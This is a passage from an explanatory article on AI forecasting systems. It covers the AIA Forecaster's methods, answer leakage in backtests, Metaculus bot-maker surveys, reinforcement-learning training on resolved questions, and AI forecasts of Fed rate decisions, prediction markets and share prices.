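| Averaging ten forecasts | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor, compared with a plain average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Correction for hedging | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

The gains can't be added together, because the tests started from different versions of the system.

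### Searching the news

Each agent chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one. If it learns that a minister has resigned, it can look up the likely successor. Alur and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, in which the model writes three queries in advance and gets all the results at once. They also tried two unnamed commercial search services. With the weaker service and fixed queries, the system scored 0.1217, hardly better than the 0.1230 it scored with no search at all. With the stronger service, it scored 0.1174 with fixed queries and 0.1140 when it chose each search based on earlier results.

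This may explain why Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that giving models news articles didn't help. Another reason is that their models could see market prices, which already reflect much of the news. On the 76 market questions in the test, the AIA system scored 0.116 with neither search nor prices, 0.103 with only prices, 0.085 with only search, and 0.075 with both.

Search made a much larger difference in a live test in August 2025, when the researchers ran the system on open prediction markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the model must often have been confident of the wrong outcome. Its training data ended more than a year earlier, and markets days from closing tend to depend on recent news. On many ForecastBench questions, though,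 a model can do fairly well from historical frequencies alone.

### Ten forecasts of the same question

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question, because one run may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging several runs reduces this random error. If n forecasts p₁ to pₙ have the mean p̄, and the outcome is o, then

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

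The left side is the average Brier score of the individual forecasts. The first term on the right is the Brier score of their mean, and the second is their variance, which can't be negative. The mean therefore always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of the two forecasts.

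In the AIA tests, averaging ten forecasts improved the score by 0.0042. The square root of that is about 0.065, so a single forecast was typically six or seven percentage points away from the average. On a separate set of market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts, with a small further gain up to fifteen. Using the median instead of the mean made almost no difference.

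### The supervisor

Alur and colleagues first asked a language model to read the ten forecasts and produce a better one. The resulting forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to unusual forecasts. Asking it to pick the best of the ten was worse still, at 0.1191.

In the version they adopted, the supervisor has a narrower job. If two agents disagree because they used different base rates, for example, the supervisor can look up the correct figure. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only when its confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

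The supervisor's gain of 0.0015 over the plain average is weak evidence that it helps. A single forecast scores 0.1182 in one of the paper's tests and 0.1199 in another, a larger difference than the supervisor's apparent gain. Applying the final correction to the plain average also gives 0.1076, the same as the system's headline score, so it is unclear whether the supervisor contributed to that score.

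xAI's ForecastBench system, which averages eight runs, does without both a supervisor and a correction, according to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of how fake news affects AI forecasters. Two xAI entries were among those statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026, so a newer model can apparently reach that level with only the first two steps.

### Correcting for hedging

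Language models often give probabilities too close to 50%. In the paper's example, a model had to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It calculated a more than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues suspect that this caution comes from training on human ratings of the model's answers.

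They correct it with a form of Platt scaling, a standard method for adjusting probabilities:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73

For a forecast of 70%, the odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives 4.34, and converting those odds back to a probability gives 4.34/5.34, or 81%. A forecast of 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same.

Whether this helps depends on how much the model was hedging. If events it rates at 70% happen 81% of the time, the correction improves its expected Brier score by (0.81 − 0.70)², or about 0.012. If they happen 70% of the time, the correction worsens the score by the same amount. It breaks even if they happen about 76% of the time.

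The researchers took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work because fitting it to their test questions could have made the system look better than it was. Fitting would have improved the score only from 0.1076 to 0.1071. The superforecasters' median also improves with a correction of almost the same strength, a = 1.72. Tetlock's superforecaster teams had not needed a correction, but the ForecastBench superforecasters worked alone for part of the time. The AIA system was still slightly ahead when both sides were corrected.

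The correction is riskier under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. The correction turns a forecast of 97% into 99.8%, which gains about 3 points if the event happens and loses about 250 if it doesn't.

### Backtested scores

| Forecaster | 498 ForecastBench forecasts | 76 market questions among them | 1,610 forecasts on liquid markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
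| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.0740 | n/a |
| Market price | n/a | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |
| o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |

On the full ForecastBench set, the AIA system was slightly more accurate than the superforecasters, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15). A later version of the set, with 602 forecasts, gave a similar result (0.1099 against 0.1152, p = 0.09). The paper calls the two statistically indistinguishable, which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. This comparison is still more sensitive than the July 2026 one because both sides answered the same questions.

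The superforecasters' score here is worse than the 0.096 that Karger and colleagues reported because the paper counts every forecast equally, and 422 of the 498 come from data series. Giving the two types of question equal weight, as ForecastBench does, would put the AIA system at about 0.094 and the superforecasters at about 0.096, cutting the system's lead by more than half. The system's score on market questions also depends on having the market price in its prompt. Without the price, it scored 0.085 on those questions, well behind the superforecasters, who had seen market prices.

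The researchers considered ForecastBench fairly easy, so they built a harder test from markets on a prediction-market platform. They chose 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, and left out sport, weather and any market with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each market as of five different dates. It scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106 (p = 0.057). Because the five forecasts on each market share one outcome, the 1,610 forecasts provide less evidence than forecasts on 1,610 separate questions would.

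### Losing to the market and still improving it

The researchers also tested a weighted average of the two forecasts, with two-thirds of the weight on the market price and one-third on the AIA system. The average scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone.

This is possible because the two make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gives them 50% and 90%, for an average Brier score of 0.13. The AI system gives them 80% and 45%, for a worse average of 0.17. With two-thirds of the weight on the market, the blended forecasts are 60% and 75%, which average 0.11. The blend reduces the market's larger error, on the first event, and the AI system's larger error, on the second.

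The general rule follows from the equation for averaging. Let A be the AI system's Brier score, M the market's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. Giving the AI system a weight of w produces a score of

wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

A blend that gives the AI system a small weight beats the market whenever A − M is less than D. The AI system can therefore be less accurate than the market and still be useful, if its forecasts differ enough from the market's. Here A − M was 0.015. The published scores imply that D was about 0.043, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points.

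If a forecaster only added random noise to the market price, its A − M would equal D and the blend would gain nothing. The AIA system's disagreements with the market must therefore have contained some real information. The 95% interval for the system's best weight in the blend is 0.12 to 0.47, which is probably too narrow because the markets repeat. The paper gives no interval for the score improvement of about 0.005.

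On the easier ForecastBench market questions, combining the system's forecast with the market price slightly worsened its score, from 0.075 to 0.079. The price was already among the system's inputs, so adding it again provided no new information.

### When a backtest leaks the answer

A test on past questions, called a backtest, gives researchers hundreds of scores without months of waiting, but the scores mean little if the system can find out what happened. This problem, called leakage, can come from the model's training data or from its searches. Alur and colleagues dealt with leakage from training data by using o3, whose training data ended before the questions opened.

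Searches are harder to control. The researchers asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry and told it to use nothing published after 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. A search with the same cut-off about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned his later results from an updated Wikipedia page.

The researchers blocked pages that often caused such problems, including several chess players' Wikipedia entries and sites with historical share prices or weather. They also had a language model check search results for leaks. They examined a sample of 502 results by hand and found 25 leaks, 16 of which the model had caught. They estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak. Removing every result the model had flagged changed the system's score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

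The 1.65% estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of all results, which makes the checker look better at catching leaks than it is. Of the 421 unflagged results in the sample, nine contained leaks, or about 2%. Applying that rate to all unflagged results raises the estimate to roughly 3%. Removing the flagged results does not remove the leaks the checker missed.

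Even a few leaks could explain the system's small lead over the superforecasters. If a leak makes the forecast on a typical question perfect, leaks on 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead of 0.0034. Leaks on nearly a fifth of the questions would be needed to hide a deficit of 0.02, about the size of the superforecasters' lead on the live benchmark in October 2025. It is therefore safer to say that the system was close to the superforecasters than that it was ahead of them.

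Leaks on that scale occurred when the researchers ran their pipeline with gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model. It scored 0.1076 on the liquid markets and appeared to beat the market price. The researchers then found that 17% of its searches had returned leaks, affecting 57% of the questions, and dismissed the score as illusory.

A separate audit found that search engines enforce date limits poorly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 pages for each of 393 past Metaculus questions, using Google's filter for pages from before a chosen date. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. Some pages had been updated since publication or displayed the wrong date. Others were old articles with links to recent news beside them. A page could also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event.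 For example, a timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war revealed that none had started by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of these pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer itself. They chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model judged which pages leaked, but its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers.

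### Why Metaculus distrusts parity claims from backtests

In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, published in May, Metaculus wrote that it did not accept backtests as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster. It considered the AIA paper the best attempt so far, but pointed out that the paper's only live comparison was with the market, on 64 questions. The system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, a difference the AIA researchers said was too uncertain to count as a win. Metaculus also noted that people had consistently finished ahead of bots in live contests.

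Backtests also let developers tune a system on the questions used to score it, which no date filter can prevent. Alur and colleagues compared search methods and ways of combining forecasts on the same ForecastBench questions that produced their headline score. Choosing the options that did best on those questions inflates the final score somewhat, which gives the system an advantage over the superforecasters, who had only one attempt.

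Metaculus had good reason to be cautious because of claims made in 2024. That year, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced that language models were superhuman forecasters. Their system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, better than the Metaculus crowd's 0.0952, but only after a Platt correction that they did not apply to the crowd. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. The result also did not hold on a different set of questions.

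Live results have since moved towards the AIA paper's conclusion, with near-ties on ForecastBench and in Metaculus's contests in 2026. Those results came from newer systems, so they don't show that the AIA Forecaster had reached parity in 2025.

### What bot makers report

Metaculus surveys the developers in its bot tournaments after each season. Metaculus received 39 responses for fall 2025, and for spring 2026 Metaculus compared the methods of 42 bots with their average scores. The results for several practices changed a lot between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that a practice and a high score always went together, and 0 would mean no relationship:

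| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |

The two surveys compared different groups of bots, so the second isn't an exact repeat of the first, but the fall findings are still too unstable to rely on. Metaculus tested 33 features in spring, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Four features had p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The strongest was using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, with a correlation of 0.42 and a p-value of 0.007. Successful bots are overrepresented because prize winners had to answer the survey while others could ignore it.

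Bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse in the spring survey (−0.19). This is much weaker evidence than the AIA test, which compared the same system with and without averaging. Developers who average their forecasts may differ from the others in many ways, and a survey can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of averaging.

In the survey, bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower (−0.30, p = 0.055 before the correction for multiple tests). Several developers told Metaculus that they had tried this and given it up. One had placed 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then dropped to about 63rd after adding this adjustment and several other features. Metaculus had earlier found that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 (p < 0.001). But a fitted correction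 can move forecasts in either direction, so that finding doesn't support a fixed push away from 50%. A value of *a* that suits o3 may also push newer models' forecasts too far. One developer blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident.

The evidence that the model matters is stronger, because Metaculus runs many models with the same prompt. In spring 2026, it entered eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned for longer. That version scored higher in all eight pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, this would happen once in 256 tries, although the pairs aren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 without.

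The choice of search service seems to matter less than Alur and colleagues found. Metaculus ran the model DeepSeek-R1 with eleven search setups that spring, and the differences were small enough to be noise. Many developers still named research as their main bottleneck. One wrote that many of their bot's mistakes came from lacking the latest figure or underestimating how much it could change. Another started with 13 roles for language models, including a proponent and an opponent, and found that two models did about as well at lower cost.

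### How much a scaffold is worth

Early in 2025, the model seemed to matter more than the scaffold. Metaculus's own bots often beat more elaborate entries, though they did only one search, used one short prompt and averaged five forecasts. Scaffolds could still make a large difference. Metaculus reported that a hobbyist's bot using only GPT-4o and its smaller version came 8th, while Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot came 44th.

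The best simple bot then slipped from 2nd of 96 entrants in mid-2025 to 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Its fall and spring places were both at about the top 10% of the field. Some of the decline may also be due to newer models. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged throughout the spring season, while other developers could upgrade theirs, and nine of the ten highest-placed developers in the survey used GPT-5.4.

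Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves a bot's score about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. The best models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the midpoint of that range, 8 points, equals roughly nine months of progress. The full range is about six to twelve months.

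The estimate is probably too high for a typical good scaffold. Metaculus chose the five bots because they had scored well, and some of that success was probably luck. The calculation also assumes that models improve at a steady rate. In November 2026, Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, without giving a calculation. That comparison should give a smaller gap, because ChatGPT and Claude can search the web repeatedly, while Metaculus's simple bots search only once.

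## Models trained on questions that have resolved

The bots and systems described so far mostly run on general commercial models, and their developers improve them by changing the scaffold. A developer can also train the model itself on thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use the same method for mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer immediately. To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers of forecasting models use past events that happened after the model's original training data ended.

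### Writing questions from old news

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. People write only a limited number of such questions, so the researchers added roughly 100,000 software-generated ones. Several of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models.

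In an example from Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster*, a program might turn a January 2025 article about Capital One's planned takeover of Discover into the question of whether regulators would approve the deal by 31 March. Another program then searches later articles for the answer. The model being trained is given only the earlier news. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which Tetlock co-wrote, includes a question about whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before March 2026. The model had to answer from articles published by 15 January.

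Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated questions with a short answer instead of a yes or no, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives an answer and the probability that it is right. They reasoned that bad reasoning about a yes-or-no question still reaches the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Lucky guesses are much rarer on short-answer questions. However, training only on these questions didn't improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, so they used a mixture of both types.

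### One training step

Suppose that an event has a true chance of 20%, and that the model answers the question four times, with forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. The training then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

| Forecast | Reward, no event | Advantage, no event | Reward, event | Advantage, event | Average advantage |
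|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.065 | −0.81 | −0.235 | +0.005 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.035 | −0.64 | −0.065 | +0.015 |
| 30% | −0.09 | −0.015 | −0.49 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| 40% | −0.16 | −0.085 | −0.36 | +0.215 | −0.025 |

If the event doesn't happen, the step makes the answers that ended in 10% and 20% a little more likely and the other two less likely. The step applies to the whole written answer, so it also reinforces the reasoning that led to those numbers, such as starting from a base rate. If the event happens, the correct forecast of 20% has a negative advantage, and the step favours 40%, the worst of the four forecasts.

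The last column weights the two outcomes by their true chances, 80% and 20%. Over many similar questions, the 20% forecast scores best, because the Brier score is proper. But its average lead over the 10% forecast is 0.010, while the standard deviation of that lead on a single question is 0.08. The average lead reaches twice its standard error after (2 × 0.08/0.010)², or about 256, such questions. Distinguishing the 20% forecast from a 40% forecast by the same standard takes only 64 questions. Training can therefore correct large errors fairly quickly, but it needs far more questions to correct small ones.

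*We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a post by a developer who wrote an Oxford thesis on the subject, compares unlucky outcomes to typos in the text from which language models first learn to predict the next word. A model is sometimes penalized for a good prediction because the next word was a typo. Developers make smaller changes to the model as training goes on, so that such accidents average out. Generating more forecasts per question doesn't solve the problem, because they are all scored against the same outcome. A public recipe, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, uses 32 forecasts per question but also averages over 16 questions in each step. It goes through 1,024 questions twice, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

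### How training can cause overconfidence

The standard version of this algorithm, called GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this makes models overconfident about uncertain events. In the example above, the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.057 when the event doesn't happen and 0.168 when it does. Dividing by these figures therefore enlarges the reward for being confidently right about three times as much as the penalty for a confident mistake. The average advantage becomes 0.64 for the 10% forecast and 0.42 for the 20% forecast, so training pushes the model's forecasts below the true chance.

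In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the standard version gave 1% to every kind of event with a true chance below 50% and 99% to every kind with a true chance above it. Without the division, the forecasts were well calibrated. Turtel and colleagues had the same problem with real questions in 2025. After standard training, 39% of their model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale. The model gave exactly zero probability to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron.

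Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and to write gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Questions that give away their answers

A news article used to generate a question usually contains the answer, and the question can easily reveal it. Chandak and colleagues used a model to generate about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Of the questions it selected, more than 40% contained the answer word for word, despite instructions to avoid this. Rewriting fixed or removed about 90% of these, and a text search found the rest. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

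The researchers tested how much this mattered by training the same model on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. When the researchers removed the leaks, training improved the model. Training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied gave a better result than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

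A text search can't catch subtler hints. The question about Ukraine's prime minister implies that somebody will be confirmed by that date. The timing of a resolution can also reveal the answer. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and has already resolved in June, the answer is probably yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose scheduled closing dates had already passed when they collected the data. Newspapers also report some events late, so an article from just before the official resolution date may already contain the outcome. Chandak and colleagues gave their model only articles from at least a month before that date.

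### How much the trained models improved

These are the results of three training projects. Model size is in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Project | Model size | Training questions | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 (Brier) | 14 | about 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 (Brier) | 120 | 7,076 | 0.186 | 0.165 | Always 28.5%: 0.204 |
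| Mantic, 2026 (higher is better) | 120 | about 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly lower |

The 2025 model was probably much smaller than o1, but it beat o1 by 0.011 on 1,265 Polymarket questions. It was far behind the market price, which scored 0.151. The model's score combined seven runs, which may account for part of its lead over o1, since averaging also helped the AIA Forecaster. A version trained with a different algorithm scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 wasn't significant.

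The 2026 experiment gives clearer evidence that training works, because the researchers compared the same model before and after training, using the same prompts. On 965 new questions, its average calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057. Its ability to rank events that happened above those that didn't rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the gain seems to have come from better calibration, and a correction formula fitted to past questions might have provided some of it with less computation. Turtel and colleagues also tried four other proper scores as rewards. These gave Brier scores of 0.165 to 0.173, so the choice of score mattered less than the training.

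The model that Chandak and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, and nearly all its training was on open-ended questions. On 302 such questions from May to August 2025, it scored better than gpt-oss-120b, a model fifteen times its size, on a version of the Brier score adapted to open-ended questions. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better.

### Mantic's model and the value of research

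In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reported Mantic's result from training gpt-oss-120b to forecast. Both companies have an interest in the result, since Thinking Machines sells the training service and Mantic sells forecasts. Mantic's research agents gathered information on each question in advance, and the model made eight forecasts from that fixed summary. Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from the spring 2025 Metaculus bot tournament, using a logarithmic score. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, which means that the typical probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

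The training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, so some were about events later than those in the test. The model could have learned something from their background material about how the test questions turned out. The effect is probably small, because the training rewards forecasts and doesn't make the model memorise articles, but Mantic's lead over Gemini 3 Pro was small enough for a minor leak to matter. The 2025 team ruled out such a leak by testing only on questions dated after the last training question had resolved.

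Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training raised the score by only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them. The research and tools therefore helped this model more than training did. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a similar limit. When the developer trained models on summaries prepared in advance, the models' scores stopped improving at a level that depended on how much information the summaries contained. *FutureWorld* (2026), which presents a system for training on events as they unfold, criticises this approach because it does not train the model to search.

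The alternative is to let the model search during training while hiding everything published after the forecast date. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gave models of up to 14 billion parameters a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia pages. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* added archived web pages, news search and financial data, and trained a larger open model, DeepSeek V3.1. In a backtest on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026, the trained model easily beat much larger commercial models that used the same tools. The developer tested many versions on those 100 questions, so the best score is probably partly luck. One version also won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus contests, but the developer says the method doesn't yet beat the best scaffolded systems.

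### Lightning Rod's claim for Foresight V4

Lightning Rod Labs sells a series of small trained models called Foresight. Its *Foresight-32B* reports a live test of an early version on 251 Polymarket questions in summer 2025. The model scored 0.199 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.205. In the company's 2025 paper, it took 1,265 questions to show that a lead of 0.011 was significant, so a lead of 0.006 on 251 questions could easily be luck.

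The company makes a much bolder claim in Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4*, that "nothing forecasts better" at any price. On Polymarket questions that resolved in early 2026, it reports these Brier scores:

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Foresight V4 | 0.1633 |
| Foresight V3 | 0.1711 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1783 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1903 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1927 |

Lightning Rod chose the questions and gave every model the same background material, so none of them could do its own research. This is close to how the company trains its models, and it removes one of the main strengths of a good scaffold. The announcement doesn't give the number of questions or a margin of error.

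ForecastBench provides an outside check, but only on the previous version, Foresight V3. According to Lightning Rod Labs (2026), V3 was fourth on the leaderboard on 6 July 2026 with an index of 67.7, behind the superforecasters, who were first with 69.3, and two other AI systems. V3 had beaten every general model in the company's own test, but it didn't lead on ForecastBench, where entrants could do their own research. Fourth place is still impressive for a model that runs on a single graphics processor. The company had submitted V4 by then, but it wasn't ranked yet, so the July leaderboard doesn't support the claim that nothing is better.

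### Training a model or waiting for a newer one

In its May 2026 review, Metaculus concluded that training could bring small open models close to the previous generation of commercial ones, but that most trained models hadn't matched the best models of their time. Mantic's model was the exception. Results from live contests are consistent with this. According to the Thinking Machines post, Mantic placed in the top ten of the 2025 Metaculus Cups using general models without any forecasting training. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament, and its maker told Metaculus that it relied on commercial models and several research services.

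A developer who uses a general model can switch to a better one as soon as it comes out. Dan Schwarz, the head of FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that his company tested Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release and found it the best single-agent forecaster on its leaderboard. That result came from a backtest, and FutureSearch sells forecasts. A model trained on resolved questions takes longer to replace. Chandak and colleagues point out that a set of questions loses its value when a newer model's training data covers the outcomes, so developers have to keep generating new ones.

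Training is easier to justify when cost matters. Lightning Rod charges $3.30 for 1,000 forecasts in V4's cheapest mode, which it says is about a sixth of what GPT-5 costs. A trained model may also be useful alongside general ones, because it makes different mistakes. When Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts, it took two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It chose that combination using the same questions it used for scoring, which exaggerates the benefit. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it also combines its own trained models with commercial ones. It did not say how much the trained models contribute.

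## AI forecasts of interest rates, prediction markets and share prices

Traders lose money when they are wrong, so a market price is a demanding standard for an AI forecaster. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did as well as the market, and Good Judgment's own superforecasters did better than both. Harford, a columnist for the newspaper, likewise writes that AI systems are no better or worse than the market at forecasting interest rates.

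The test was a backtest that began in November 2024 and controlled for the date the model's training data ended. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so it made only about 13 decisions between then and April 2026. A tie on so few decisions does not rule out a real difference in either direction.

Good Judgment mainly objects that the system took much of its answer from the market. The system's explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed its starting points as Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts the prices of interest rate futures into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs". GPT-4.5 had similarly copied the prices in its prompts on ForecastBench.

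In September 2025, the superforecasters kept their forecast of a Fed rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90% before converging. The Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0. But if the true chance was 92%, forecasting 100% had an expected score 0.0064 worse than forecasting 92%, so one cut can't show which forecast was better.

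The superforecasters' longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times, as finding them ahead of the market on Fed decisions in 2023, 2024 and part of 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, which summarises another of Suss's articles, reports that they were on average 30% more accurate than futures in 2024 and 2025. The Fed had only 16 scheduled meetings in those two years. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* looked for recent meetings of four central banks with forecasts from both superforecasters and Polymarket, and found 25.

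Just before a Fed meeting, there is very little room to improve on a prediction market's forecast of the rate decision. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reported on a study of Kalshi, a US prediction market. On the day before each Fed decision from 2022 to mid-2025, Kalshi's traders favoured the outcome that happened. A forecaster can still beat such a market weeks ahead, or by being more confident on the last day, but that extra confidence barely improves a Brier score.

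Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers can't avoid following the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises and the superforecasters correctly barely changed their forecasts. This argument goes too far, because superforecasters can see futures prices too, and a developer can tell an AI system to give those prices less weight or not show them to it at all.

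Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the Fed's rate-setting committee, using a language model agent for each member. The agents received the economic data available at the time, including conditions in the Fed's regional districts. In a backtest of 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change 91% of the time, so it was wrong about 20 times. Its predicted rate was within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual rate 94% of the time, but the Fed usually moves by a quarter point, so predicting no change before an ordinary cut would count as a success. Accuracy was similar before and after the end of the model's training data, which is some evidence against leakage, although few of the 218 meetings can have come afterwards.

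### Three claims of success

The best-known claim of profit comes from Preseen's founder. Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that he had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. South Park Commons, which backs the company, puts the total at roughly $1.9 million and says he made it before Preseen existed. The public evidence is his own account, repeated by this investor and by a writer who believed it. Even if the account is accurate, he used an earlier tool, so his profit is weak evidence about the system Preseen now sells.

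Alexander also wrote that the company claimed to have multiplied its money by 100,000, which would have turned $35 into $3.5 million. Going from $35 to $2 million is a factor of about 57,000, or about 54,000 if the final amount was $1.9 million. Even a factor of 57,000 is extraordinary, since it means multiplying the money by about 4.8 every month.

On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch forecast every company in the S&P 500 index and built a portfolio that bet on the most undervalued shares and against the most overvalued, without favouring any industry. The company says that by May 2026 the portfolio had beaten the index with 21% annualised alpha (return that movements in the overall market don't explain), or about 16% over the nine months. Alexander had heard a figure of 25%, and acknowledged that it could be luck.

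FutureSearch also reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. This is the portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns fluctuate, normally over a year. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of years gives a rough test for luck: 3.1 × √0.77 ≈ 2.7 standard errors above zero. A portfolio with no advantage would do this well less than 1% of the time, provided that FutureSearch had not tried several portfolios and reported the best.

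The company published its rankings in advance, with some behind a paywall, so this claim is better documented than the Kalshi one. But the portfolio held no real money, and real investors pay to trade and to borrow the shares they bet against. Schwarz, the company's head, said in an interview published by The Transcript Desk that the result shows only that one method was good ten months earlier.

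Preseen has independent evidence for its third claim. Its bot beat every human entrant to win the second-quarter 2026 round of Market Pulse, a finance tournament that Metaculus runs and scores. South Park Commons says this was the first time a bot had beaten people to win a Metaculus tournament, and that the margin was wide. The win is good evidence that the bot forecasts financial questions well, although it covers only one quarter. Market Pulse doesn't measure profit, because entrants score points for accuracy and don't have to find anyone to trade with.

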